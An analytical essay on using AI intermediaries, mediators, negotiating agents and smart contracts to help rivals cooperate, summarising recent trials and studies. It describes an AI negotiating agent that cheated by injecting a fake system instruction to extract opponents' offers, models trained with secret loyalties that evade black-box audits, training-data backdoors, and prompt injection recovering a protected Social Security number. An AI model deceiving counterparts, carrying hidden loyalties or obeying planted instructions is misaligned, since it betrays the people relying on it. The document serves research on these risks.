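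In one example, a shop sees the same customer on two days. The customer would pay the same amount on both days, and the shop knows only that this amount lies between 0 and 1. If the shop remembers a purchase on the first day, it will charge more on the second. The customer expects this and is less willing to buy on the first day, so the shop earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. Forgetting the customer overnight works like a promise not to raise the price, so a shop that forgets charges 0.5 each day and earns an average of 0.5 over the two days.

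Forgetting can also work like a threat. A carpet buyer who keeps forgetting how long the haggling has lasted will never give in, so the seller has to. It therefore carries some of the same risks as other commitment devices, including a race to use it first.

Schlegel and Sun also suggest that two countries on the brink of war could each send a general to inspect the other's bases. The generals would negotiate a settlement based on what they saw and then forget the details. In the dispute between A and B, an inspector that reported only "strong" or "weak" and then forgot the weapon would make A's proof harmless. That would prevent the wars without requiring B to commit to a higher payment first.

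No such pill exists for generals, and an AI agent sealed inside a computer can't walk around a base. It is best at judging secrets it can test inside the computer, such as software or a mathematical proof. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a defector wants to sell the KGB a list of American agents. The KGB would have to check the names against outside information before paying, which a sealed AI agent couldn't do.

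### An auditor that works for both sides

Forethought has proposed an AI auditor that would answer agreed questions for one organisation about another's files. The auditor would request any documents that seemed to be missing, and would report how good its access was and whether anyone had tried to distort its conclusions.

Forethought suggests starting with legal and financial audits. A company in a lawsuit could show that it was withholding only documents protected by legal privilege, or a business could show its viability to investors without opening its accounts. Later versions might include robots that visit offices and interview employees. Forethought thinks the useful versions will be technically difficult because they must be extremely reliable, and doubts that commercial incentives alone will attract enough funding.

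In the NDAI model, each side has its own agent, but a shared AI intermediary like this auditor has to be loyal to both sides, or at least favor neither.

### Hidden loyalties

Attestation can show which model is running, but not what someone trained it to do. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes two ways to corrupt a model. A basic backdoor makes the model misbehave when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, while a sophisticated secret loyalty makes it work for the attacker across many situations without a specific trigger. The paper lists states, company insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI agents as possible attackers. It also cites an Anthropic study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

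In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that could help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them in about 70% of conversations. They did the same for other politicians at most 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

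Audits that relied on talking to the models found nothing, even when the auditor knew which kind of conversation would activate the loyalty. When the auditor also knew the politician's name but not the activating conditions, the best method, direct questioning, exposed the loyalty in at most 17% of attempts. Rivals have a small advantage because each knows whom to suspect. But an intermediary that slightly favoured one side in close cases would probably be harder to catch than one that encouraged violence.

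Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate samples, and it picked out poisoned examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, though less accurately than at higher proportions. The 250 documents in the Anthropic study would be a far smaller fraction of a large model's data. AI companies also tend to keep their training data secret, so rivals might need a model whose training both could supervise.

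Banerjee and Aarne recommend securing the systems used for training, auditing the data, testing the finished model and monitoring it in use, but they consider all four defences underdeveloped. Rivals could also run models from several developers inside the same protected area and accept an answer only if the models agreed. This would make a hidden loyalty in one model less dangerous, unless an attacker had corrupted the others too.

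### Instructions hidden in the evidence

An honest model can still be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model has to read. AI intermediaries are particularly vulnerable because the parties who want to influence them also supply their evidence. For example, an inventor could hide an instruction in a technical description for the buyer's agent to offer its whole budget.

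*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested a personal assistant that held a nine-digit US Social Security number. The assistant never revealed the number when asked directly. But the researchers used planted instructions to recover the full number in about 74% of trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and about 41% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The budget in the NDAI model limits how much money a manipulated agent can lose, but protecting a secret requires a different kind of limit. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes restricting what may enter and leave the protected area and tracking which private data could influence each output. The AI model would also keep no memory between sessions. These restrictions limit what a successful manipulation can extract, but the AI model could still reach the wrong verdict.

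### Leaks through permitted answers

Models can leak secrets without any hidden instructions. In another experiment, Fairoze and colleagues gave eight models a secret number and sent them harmless, unrelated requests. All eight refused to reveal the number when asked directly, but the researchers could still infer it from patterns in their ordinary answers. They reconstructed a four-digit number exactly in 82% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6, which leaked the most at that length. More capable models tended to leak more, although two of the eight leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more. The attacker needs to know the secret's length and to have practised on the same model. A rival who had agreed to use that model could easily practise on it.

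Prose can reveal a secret subject as well as a secret number. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it and asked for a short story. The word never appeared, but a second model shown two stories could match the word to the right one up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When told to avoid anything connected with the word, most models strayed so far from the subject that the avoidance was a clue. Short jokes revealed nothing, because several models told the same stock jokes whatever the word was. People seem to be better at controlling what they reveal. In *SNEAK*, Avsian and Heck (2026) found that humans scored up to four times as high as models at informing an ally without tipping off an opponent.

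These results favour short answers from a fixed list. A single "yes" or "no" can carry only one bit of information, even if a model uses it to leak part of the secret. But 20 answers are enough to pick out one possibility from a million, so the parties also have to limit the number of questions. The timing of an answer can leak information too. If a buyer's agent could walk away at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments, its choice of moment could carry about 10 bits, even if the hardware had deleted everything else. Releasing every result at a fixed time would prevent this.

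Even one bit of information can sometimes reveal too much. Stephenson and colleagues point out that during the Second World War, just confirming that the Manhattan Project had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends.

Rivals who need longer answers could use a filter. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a prototype that runs a language model in trusted hardware and controls what comes out:

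- They trained the model to resist attempts to extract protected details word for word.
- A second model checks each answer for leaks and, if it finds one, rewrites the answer without the protected details.
- The main model always generates the same amount of text, with padding that the system later removes, so the time it takes doesn't reveal the answer's length.
- The hardware signs hashes of the model, its instructions, the inputs and the output, which lets the parties check that nobody has switched them.

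Duddu and He report negligible leakage, with scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests falling by less than six percentage points. However, they used fairly small models and told the system in advance which details to protect. They also measured indirect leaks by asking another language model whether an answer revealed a secret. Fairoze and colleagues showed that such checks can miss patterns that a trained attacker can read, so the true leakage may be higher.

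### Forged evidence

An AI intermediary can also reach the wrong conclusion if a party gives it false documents. The signed hashes in Duddu and He's prototype prove which files the model read, but not that the files are genuine. An organisation could even build a whole environment of invented emails, accounts and computer logs that all support the same story. AI makes such forgeries easier to produce.

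Forethought suggests building prototypes that try to tell real environments from counterfeit ones and measuring how often they succeed. Bottazzi and Park's results are a reason for caution, because many of their agents shared more after reading an unsupported claim that they were safe.

Evidence from outside the organisation would help. For example, an auditor could compare a company's accounts with records signed by its bank. A company could also publish a hash of its logs every day, starting long before anyone asked for an audit. It then couldn't rewrite old logs without the auditor noticing, although it could have recorded false entries from the start.

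## Trials of AI mediators and AI negotiators

An AI intermediary that kept every secret would be of little use if it couldn't help people agree. Researchers have tested AI as a mediator, which hears all sides and suggests terms but leaves the decision to them, and as a delegate, which bargains for one side and can accept a deal on its behalf.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known mediation experiments used Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system on 5,734 adults in the UK, usually in groups of five. The groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

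The system works by simulating an election, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain:

1. Each member of the group privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings and picks the best drafts. Its counting rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
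5. The members rank these drafts themselves and privately criticise the winner. The system then writes revised statements, and the members vote again.

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The AI's statements were about 20% longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The AI's lead was modest, and the experiment didn't include professional mediators.

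The discussions also changed some people's minds. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage-point gap between the two sides of a question, so a group split three to two scores 20 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions.

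This shift may come from consulting each person privately and then proposing shared wording, rather than from the AI itself, because opinions converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's. The effect also varied by topic. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit didn't change.

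A mediator could raise agreement by pleasing the majority and ignoring everyone else. The researchers checked for this by comparing the position of each statement with the opinions it was based on. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had 29% of the influence on the first statements. After the round of criticism, their influence rose to 36%.

Critics objected more to the idea of an AI mediator than to the reported results. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science* (2025), Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it more objective than it was. Its designers had chosen how to train the models and how to count the rankings, and other choices could have produced other statements. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández argues that the system gives humans a secondary role in their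 own deliberation. The blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025) reports that Habermas said the researchers had misunderstood his theory.

### Mediation trials since 2025

Later trials put money at stake and produced weaker results. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) describes two experiments in which 879 people discussed how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 at stake in total. An AI facilitator joined some of the discussions. It didn't significantly improve consensus in either experiment, but participants preferred discussions with the facilitator. The main reason they gave was that everyone felt included, although participation was no more equal than without the AI.

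The facilitators in the experiments also measurably steered the participants. This should worry rivals, because a mediator with a hidden loyalty could steer them while they felt well treated.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested mediation in angrier conversations. In the scenario, a customer has bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller refuses a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. In all 164 disputes, a human played the seller and an AI played the buyer. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator without professional training, and some had no mediator.

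| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal | Chances to speak used to suggest a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% | 38% |
| None | 59 | 54% | – |
| Human | 50 | 58% | 7% |

The seller's negative emotion fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them, on a scale from 0 to 1, while human mediators had no significant effect. However, another AI model scored the emotions, and its scores for anger matched human judgements only moderately well.

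The AI also suggested far more trade-offs, such as a refund in return for removing a review. When the two sides cared about different things, pairs with an AI mediator seemed to find better deals than pairs with a human one, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

The differences in how many disputes ended without a deal could easily be due to chance. Even if the true gap between AI and human mediators were as large as the one in the table, a trial would need roughly 340 disputes in each group to detect it reliably. This trial was therefore too small to tell whether an AI mediator would prevent many failed negotiations or none.

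### A competition between AI negotiators

Researchers have tested delegates on a much larger scale, because two AI agents can bargain without people. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes an international competition run from MIT. The first version covers 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations. The final version covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

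Each entrant wrote instructions for an agent, and every agent then bargained with every other. All ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions differed. The agents haggled over the price of a chair, a contest purely over money. They also negotiated a lease and a job offer, in which both sides could gain by giving way on the issues they cared about less. The organisers scored how much each agent won, how much value the pair created, how satisfied the other agent was and how quickly they finished.

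Friendly agents did well because they reached more deals, though on somewhat worse terms than colder agents got. Assertive agents got better terms but created less value for the two sides together. Opponents often walked away from one agent that was told to use "ruthless tactics".

These are correlations, and entrants who asked for friendliness may have written better instructions in other ways too.

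The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by working out its goals, what each issue was worth, what the other side probably wanted and when to walk away. It also had safeguards to keep this analysis from its opponents. In the first version's results, the agent with the best combined score used this approach. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked near the top for value created, value won and the other side's satisfaction.

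An agent called Inject+Voss won the most value for itself by cheating. It sent its opponents a fake system instruction to list their offers from opening to final, and promised that it wouldn't see the answers. Many opponents complied. Trusted hardware would not have protected them, because they revealed the secret in the conversation itself. GPT-4o-mini is an old and weak model, but Fairoze and colleagues' attacks on much stronger models suggest that the problem persists.

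### Buying and selling through unequal agents

MIT Sloan reports that companies including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the most detailed trial with real people and goods, a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees. Anthropic's AI model Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents with $100 each to spend then did all the bargaining without asking for approval.

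The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about one deal for every three items listed. Participants rated the deals as fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One participant ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which he had apparently not mentioned in a short interview.

The $4,000 is the total of the prices, not the value created. If a seller values a lamp at $15 and a buyer values it at $25, a sale at $20 creates $10 of value. Because everyone used an agent, the trial also cannot show how many of these deals the employees would have found by themselves.

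Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market but didn't carry out their deals. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These are large differences, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. In one case, Opus sold a broken bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

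A higher price takes from the buyer what it gives the seller, so these gains came at the other party's expense. Participants with Opus also completed about two more deals each, possibly trades that Haiku would have missed. People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs, and 11 of the 28 people who had each model once preferred their results with Haiku.

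In *Towards Fair and Trustworthy Agent-to-Agent Negotiations in Consumer Settings*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated negotiations between AI agents acting for shoppers and shops. Weaker selling agents lost up to 14% of their profit compared with negotiations between evenly matched agents, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models bargain over supply contracts 9,840 times. The agents agreed in 98.9% of cases, but the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

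When both sides used models from the same company, switching which side had the stronger model shifted about 17 percentage points of the gains. When the models came from different companies, capability poorly predicted how the gains were split. Alibaba's best Qwen model was highly capable, but it kept only 27% of the gains when selling to other companies' models.

Rivals might use the same model on both sides to avoid the problem, but they would still have to agree on which model. When a model bargained with a copy of itself in Liang and Xu's simulations, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. For two states, the choice of model could therefore shift nearly a third of the gains from one to the other.

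### Missed deals, speed and trust

An AI intermediary could help rivals find a deal they had overlooked, reach a deal sooner, or trust each other to keep it. In trials, researchers often count all three as the same kind of success, but the evidence for each is very different.

The evidence that AI can find overlooked deals is fairly good. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 matched or beat trained business students in negotiation exercises, and newer models are probably better still. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such skill helps people who bargain with one another. The study had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with each player knowing only what the chips were worth to themselves. Depending on the round, an AI could advise players, comment on their proposals or take over their turn.

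The AI's proposals created more value for the group than the players' own, whichever role it had. But when players had the final say, they often changed or ignored its suggestions. Only the rounds in which players could delegate to the AI produced a significant gain for the group. Players who weren't using the AI also gained 21.6% more when others delegated. Even so, 44% of participants liked the AI best as an adviser, and only 19% as a delegate. Governments would surely also want the final say over a treaty, and might therefore lose much of the benefit.

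AI saves time on bargaining. The Habermas Machine wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2026) describes a platform that can cut negotiations between farmers and food buyers from days to 22 seconds. The agents in Liang and Xu's simulations took about three rounds to agree, compared with a theoretical ideal of 1.25, but extra rounds matter little if each takes seconds. A treaty takes years partly because governments have to persuade their own legislatures, armed forces and allies, and they would still have to do so if bargaining were faster.

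There is little evidence that AI makes people trust each other more. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics of the Habermas Machine study, but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. The study's main results concern agreement. People can agree on a statement, or like a mediator as participants did in the charity experiments, without coming to trust each other.

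Using an AI delegate may make the other side less generous. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled as human offered about 3.3 points to opponents labelled as human and 2.4 to opponents labelled as AI. The gap was only a little smaller, 3.2 against 2.5, when the AI was presented as a delegate.

The employees in Project Deal handed over the goods they had promised, but they were colleagues who exchanged them at a party soon afterwards. None of these trials required anyone to keep a promise for months while the temptation to break it grew.

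### From volunteers to hostile states

No diplomats took part in any of these trials. Zhu and colleagues note that AI has played the board game Diplomacy at a human level. Players in that game can break their promises, as states can, but a player who trusts the wrong ally loses only a game. The sellers in the jersey dispute could earn at most $3 extra, and about half of the disputes still ended without a deal. Real leaders would have far more reason to be careful, which could make them more willing to compromise or more suspicious of any compromise an AI suggested.

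The trials also gave people good reasons to be honest with the AI, whereas states would have reason to lie to it. Hale and Gratch showed their mediators how much each side cared about every issue, and paid the sellers according to their stated preferences.

Suppose two states are dividing an island and some fishing rights. Out of 100 points, A values the island at 70 and the fishing at 30, while B values them the other way round. An honest mediator aiming for equal gains gives A the island and B the fishing, which is worth 70 to each. Now suppose A claims to value both at 50. The same deal appears to give A only 50, so the mediator adds a sixth of the fishing rights to A's share. By their true values, A gets 75 and B gets about 58. If B exaggerates as well, the mediator may no longer see that the two want different things. A more skilful AI might catch some of these lies, but the limits that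 Myerson and Satterthwaite proved for unverifiable values apply to AI mediators too.

Tessler and colleagues likewise say organisers must make sure participants are ready to contribute in good faith, but nobody could ensure this for two hostile governments.

Finally, someone guaranteed the deals in these trials. Anthropic had promised its employees that the real market's trades would go ahead, and it settled the payments itself. A mediator may find terms for withdrawing troops that two states both prefer to war, but it can't stop either state from sending its troops back.

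## Smart contracts: The DAO, flight insurance and a betting market on Ukraine

Unlike a mediator, a smart contract can enforce a deal if the deal only requires transferring assets the parties have already locked up. Investors and companies have used such contracts with real money for about a decade, and some failures were expensive.

### A two-party escrow

Suppose two strangers want to swap 10 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, for a digital token. Neither wants to send first, so they use a smart contract as escrow:

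1. They agree on a short program and publish it on the blockchain, where both can read it.
2. The buyer sends 10 ether to the program's account, and the seller sends the token.
3. If both have arrived by Friday, the program sends the ether to the seller and the token to the buyer.
4. If only one has arrived, the program returns it to its owner.

Thousands of computers keep copies of the ledger, and each runs the program for itself. If one computer's owner tampers with the result, the other computers reject it. Once both deposits are in, neither a trader acting alone nor the programmer can stop the payment, unless the program includes a way to do so. The swap needs no court, so it could work between people in hostile countries.

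The program controls only what is in its account. If the buyer wanted a used car instead of a token, an oracle would have to report the delivery, and a false report would also release the money. This is called the oracle problem.

### The DAO

The DAO, short for decentralized autonomous organization, was an investment fund without managers that opened on Ethereum in spring 2016. Investors sent in ether and received tokens, which let them vote on what to fund. Flaws in the fund's own code, with no oracle involved, left nearly $200 million exposed, as Sirer (2026) recalls in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*.

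Sirer compares the main flaw to a cash machine that hands over the money before deducting it from the account. Suppose an investor with 10 ether in the fund asks for it back. The contract checks the balance, sends 10 ether and only then records that the balance is zero. But the recipient can be another program, which requests a second withdrawal as soon as the first arrives. The recorded balance is still 10, so the contract pays again, and after five rounds the investor has withdrawn 50 ether.

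In June 2016 an attacker used this trick to take about $60 million, or 5% of all ether. The contract's code allowed the withdrawals, so the network's computers processed them. One of Sirer's colleagues had described this kind of flaw in 2014, and Sirer and two others had published a warning about The DAO three weeks before the attack.

The fund's rules imposed waiting periods on withdrawals, which kept the attacker from spending the ether at once. Ethereum's developers used the time to prepare a hard fork, a change to the software that splits the ledger in two if some computers refuse it. This fork moved balances from one set of accounts to another without changing the system's rules, as Detrio (2017) explains in *EIP-779*. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, put the amount at about 12 million ether, which included ether that volunteers had drained through the same flaw to keep it from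 the attacker. Investors could then exchange 100 of their tokens for one ether.

An online poll, weighted by how much ether each voter held, decided whether the main Ethereum software would adopt the fork by default. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, announced this arrangement five days before the fork, saying that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. About 87% of the vote was in favour, but Golstein (2017), in *Vitalik Buterin*, reports a turnout of 4.5%, so the holders of less than 4% of all ether set the default.

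The operators of individual computers could still refuse the fork, but about 85% of miners, who added new entries to the ledger, switched to it. The others kept the old ledger, where the attacker's withdrawals remained valid. It survives as Ethereum Classic, which today is worth far less than 1% as much as Ethereum.

A smart contract therefore protects its parties against each other but not against a majority of the network. *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) concludes that a majority could rewrite a contract's results again. It is hard to predict whether it would. The Defiant reported on a 2019 poll in which 63% of almost 14,600 respondents said that such a rescue is never acceptable, but they were answering a hypothetical question and had no money to recover.

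The 2016 theft also hurt people who had never invested in The DAO. The price of ether fell by more than 35%, according to *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021). A state that lost a deposit through a coding error might get much less sympathy. But a state with many supporters on the network might get even a correct forfeit reversed, and its rival would have to consider that before signing.

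Sirer writes that audits have since become standard practice, and some developers use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Attempting such a proof would have exposed The DAO's flaw if the specification had included the rule that nobody can withdraw more than their balance. But a proof can't show that the specification covers everything the parties meant.

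Sirer also expects AI to find flaws faster than people can fix them. The parties can use the same AI to check a contract before they lock up any money. But a treaty might keep a deposit locked for ten years, and attackers could try again with each new model.

### Flight insurance

In September 2017 the French insurer AXA launched Fizzy, which paid passengers automatically if their flight arrived more than two hours late. It began with flights between Paris and the United States. In an example from the Futures Centre, a customer pays €5 and receives €100 after a long delay.

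The contract, stored on Ethereum, took arrival times from global air traffic databases. Nobody had to file a claim, and AXA had no say in whether a delay counted. Flight delay insurance is close to an ideal case for an oracle, because instruments record when a plane lands, several organisations publish the time, and hundreds of passengers would know if it were wrong. There is also little reason to bribe anyone with €100 at stake per policy.

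AXA closed Fizzy in November 2019, apparently for commercial rather than technical reasons. The company told Artificial Lawyer that the product had missed its sales targets because too few people wanted it and AXA hadn't found the right ways to sell it (*AXA Scraps Fizzy Insurance Smart Contract…But Still Interested in the Tech*, 2020). Laurent Benichou, who had worked on Fizzy, later advised other blockchain projects never to underestimate the cost and complexity of distribution (Insureblocks, *How can blockchain and insurance be good bedfellows?*). He had already told Sit, in the interview *French insurer adds fizz to flight delay cover* (2017), of another difficulty, which was that European law requires airlines to compensate passengers for long delays, leaving Fizzy with less to offer.

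The contract also bound AXA less tightly than the escrow binds the two traders. Finextra reported in *AXA launches blockchain to cover late flight compensation* that the compensation went to the customer's bank account. A program on a blockchain can't move euros between bank accounts, so AXA still had to make the payment. Like any insurer, it was held to its promise largely by its licence, its reputation and the courts. Artificial Lawyer notes that automatic payouts don't require a blockchain, and AXA went on offering them in weather insurance.

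Fizzy worked when the fact was public and the sum was small, but customers then had little reason to distrust an ordinary insurer. Rivals who distrust each other tend to disagree about larger sums and less obvious facts.

### A bet on a minerals deal

Polymarket is a website where people bet on public events by trading shares that pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. In March 2025 one of its markets was about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with US President Donald Trump before April. CryptoNewz's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025) reports that bettors had $7 million on the question. Between 24 and 25 March the market's estimate of the chance of a deal rose from 9% to 100%, and the market paid out as "yes".

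The two countries did not sign a deal until 30 April, a month after the market's deadline, but anyone who had bought "yes" shares at 9 cents still made about 11 times their money.

Polymarket gets its results from an oracle called UMA. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond of $750, and the outcome stands unless someone challenges it. After a challenge, holders of the UMA token vote, and those who own more tokens get more votes. In the Ukraine dispute, a large holder swayed the result by casting many "yes" votes, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Press reports at the time put this holder's share at about a quarter of the votes cast, so other voters must have chosen "yes" as well. Polymarket admitted that the market had closed too early, but said this was not a "market failure"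 and refused refunds.

In theory, token holders should vote honestly, because an oracle known for false rulings would lose customers and its token would lose value. But each holder bears only part of that loss. Suppose a false ruling would wipe $10 million off the total value of UMA tokens. Someone who owns 5% of the tokens would lose $500,000, but would still gain overall if voting for the false outcome won them a bet worth $1 million.

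UMA voters often have bets on Polymarket. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* reports that a Wall Street Journal analysis linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the outcome in about one in five disputes. The ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes.

Even honest voters would have trouble, because political events rarely have anything like a flight's recorded arrival time. In late 2025, traders had bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch in the United States by the end of the year. The company opened its American site to a small group of testers, and Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that traders disagreed over whether that made it "live". The question went to a vote. Bloomberg's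 *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in April 2026, more than $170 million in bets on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran again raised doubts about whether such platforms can settle their markets cleanly.

A contract between hostile states would depend on questions like the one about the ceasefire. Shooting may continue in one village, or a militia may ignore its government's orders, and each side will have prepared its own account of what happened.

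### AI as the judge

An AI judge would at least have no bets. It could apply a contract's wording the same way every time, and its rulings would cost very little. In the Ukraine case, the difficulty was the voters' interests rather than the facts, so a language model that read the week's news would probably have answered "no".

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. The AI drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before it takes effect. Both parties have agreed to the procedure, and a court can make the loser pay. Two states would have no such court, but a smart contract could enforce an AI's ruling up to the amount they had deposited in it.

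A larger deposit gives the parties more reason to deceive an AI judge. Hidden instructions or secret loyalties could corrupt the judge, as they could any AI intermediary, and if it searches the web, a party can also publish false reports for it to find. A contract could limit the judge to a fixed list of sources, require several models to agree, and allow time for an appeal to people with no stake in the result. These measures would make fraud harder, but they would not help with a question such as whether a state is secretly training a forbidden AI model. There may be no public reports on that, so the judge would have to rely on what inspectors and the two governments chose to tell it.

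### Devices already under attack

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that researchers should study blockchains because people already attack them for profit. Much of the theory of cooperation between AI systems assumes that commitments hold, but smart contracts and similar devices have had to coordinate programs despite opponents who stood to gain millions or even billions of dollars.

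These opponents found weaknesses that the theory leaves out. The operator who orders the waiting transactions on a blockchain can read them first. If a large purchase is about to push up a token's price, the operator can buy the token just before it and sell just afterwards. The operator can also delay a transaction. In the escrow example, this could make the seller's token miss Friday's deadline, though a single operator could not delay it for long if others took turns ordering transactions.

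The same power would matter to rivals who exchange promises. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, as in program equilibrium before it, the players submit their devices simultaneously. But on a blockchain, whoever orders the transactions could read the other side's promise and put its own first, gaining the advantage that players seek in a commitment race. Sun and colleagues expect AI agents to compete for this position, for example by flooding the network to delay a rival's commitment. Both sides could instead publish hashes of their promises and reveal the promises later, much as the parents in Kalai and colleagues' paper use sealed envelopes. Each side would then need to put down a deposit that it would lose if it refused to reveal its promise.

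I would not be enough, though, to point to ten years of attacks by thieves.

A thief gives up when an attack costs more than it earns, but a state might spend heavily to wreck an agreement even if it earns nothing by doing so.

### How large a bond must be

Suppose a party gains G by breaking its promise, and loses a bond B only if someone catches it, which happens with probability p. Its expected loss is pB, so breaking the promise doesn't pay as long as

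B ≥ G/p.

With a gain of 50 and a 0.8 chance of detection, the bond must be at least 62.5, assuming the cheater keeps the gain even when caught. If detection comes early enough to cancel the gain, the cheater keeps the 50 only 20% of the time, and a bond of 12.5 is enough.

Mistaken judges make bonds more expensive. If the oracle also punishes an honest party with probability f, then honesty saves the bond less reliably, and the condition becomes B ≥ G/(p − f). For a gain of 50:

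| Chance of catching a breach | Bond with no false alarms | Bond with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62.5 | 66.7 |
| 50% | 100 | 111.1 |
| 10% | 500 | 1,000 |

In the bottom row, an honest party facing a 5% false-alarm rate would lose 50 on average, as much as it could have gained by cheating, so few would sign such a contract. A more accurate judge, human or AI, would reduce this loss by raising fewer false alarms.

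The rival should not receive the forfeited bond, because it would then profit from a false accusation. The contract can destroy the money instead. In an example from Sun and colleagues, one of two drivers at a junction would gain 1 by driving fast when the signal calls for caution. That driver can make its obedience credible by committing to destroy more than 1 if it disobeys.

Sun and colleagues warn that penalties work poorly when cheating is occasionally worth far more than usual. They cite an incident in April 2023 that caused losses of $20 million, where the penalty was small compared with the amount that could be stolen. The standard deposit for an operator on Ethereum is 32 ether, which was worth less than $60,000 at the time.

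### Why states can't post bonds for military advantage

A military advantage is an extreme case of this problem. A state that secretly builds a decisive weapon might gain control over its rival's territory and economy, and stop fearing for its own survival. A bond equal to those gains could exceed everything the state could hand over, and it would have to be larger still if inspectors had only a modest chance of finding the weapon. The leaders who decide to cheat also don't pay the bond themselves, and a state that wins a war might take the money back.

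Someone would also have to hold the bond. If a rival held it, the rival could seize it in a crisis. A neutral country's central bank would be safer, but both sides could pressure its government. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and the war went on. The freeze is not a fair test of a bond, because Russia had never agreed to forfeit this money and may not have expected to lose access to so much of it. But it has probably made governments more reluctant to leave large sums under someone else's control.

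A blockchain has no host government, but its users could reverse the forfeiture of a bond, as they reversed the theft from The DAO. A bond of $500 billion would also take more than a third of all bitcoin, which Sirer values at about $1.4 trillion, and buying that much would drive up the price. Several neutral countries could instead hold shares of the key to an account, so that moving the money would require, say, five out of seven to agree. The two rivals would still have to find seven countries that both trusted.

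Some kinds of collateral don't need anyone to hold them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes reputation as a valuable asset that an agent can put at risk to make its promises credible. Trade works similarly, since each state can cut off the other after a breach. But a state that expects to win outright may not care much about its reputation or its trade with the loser.

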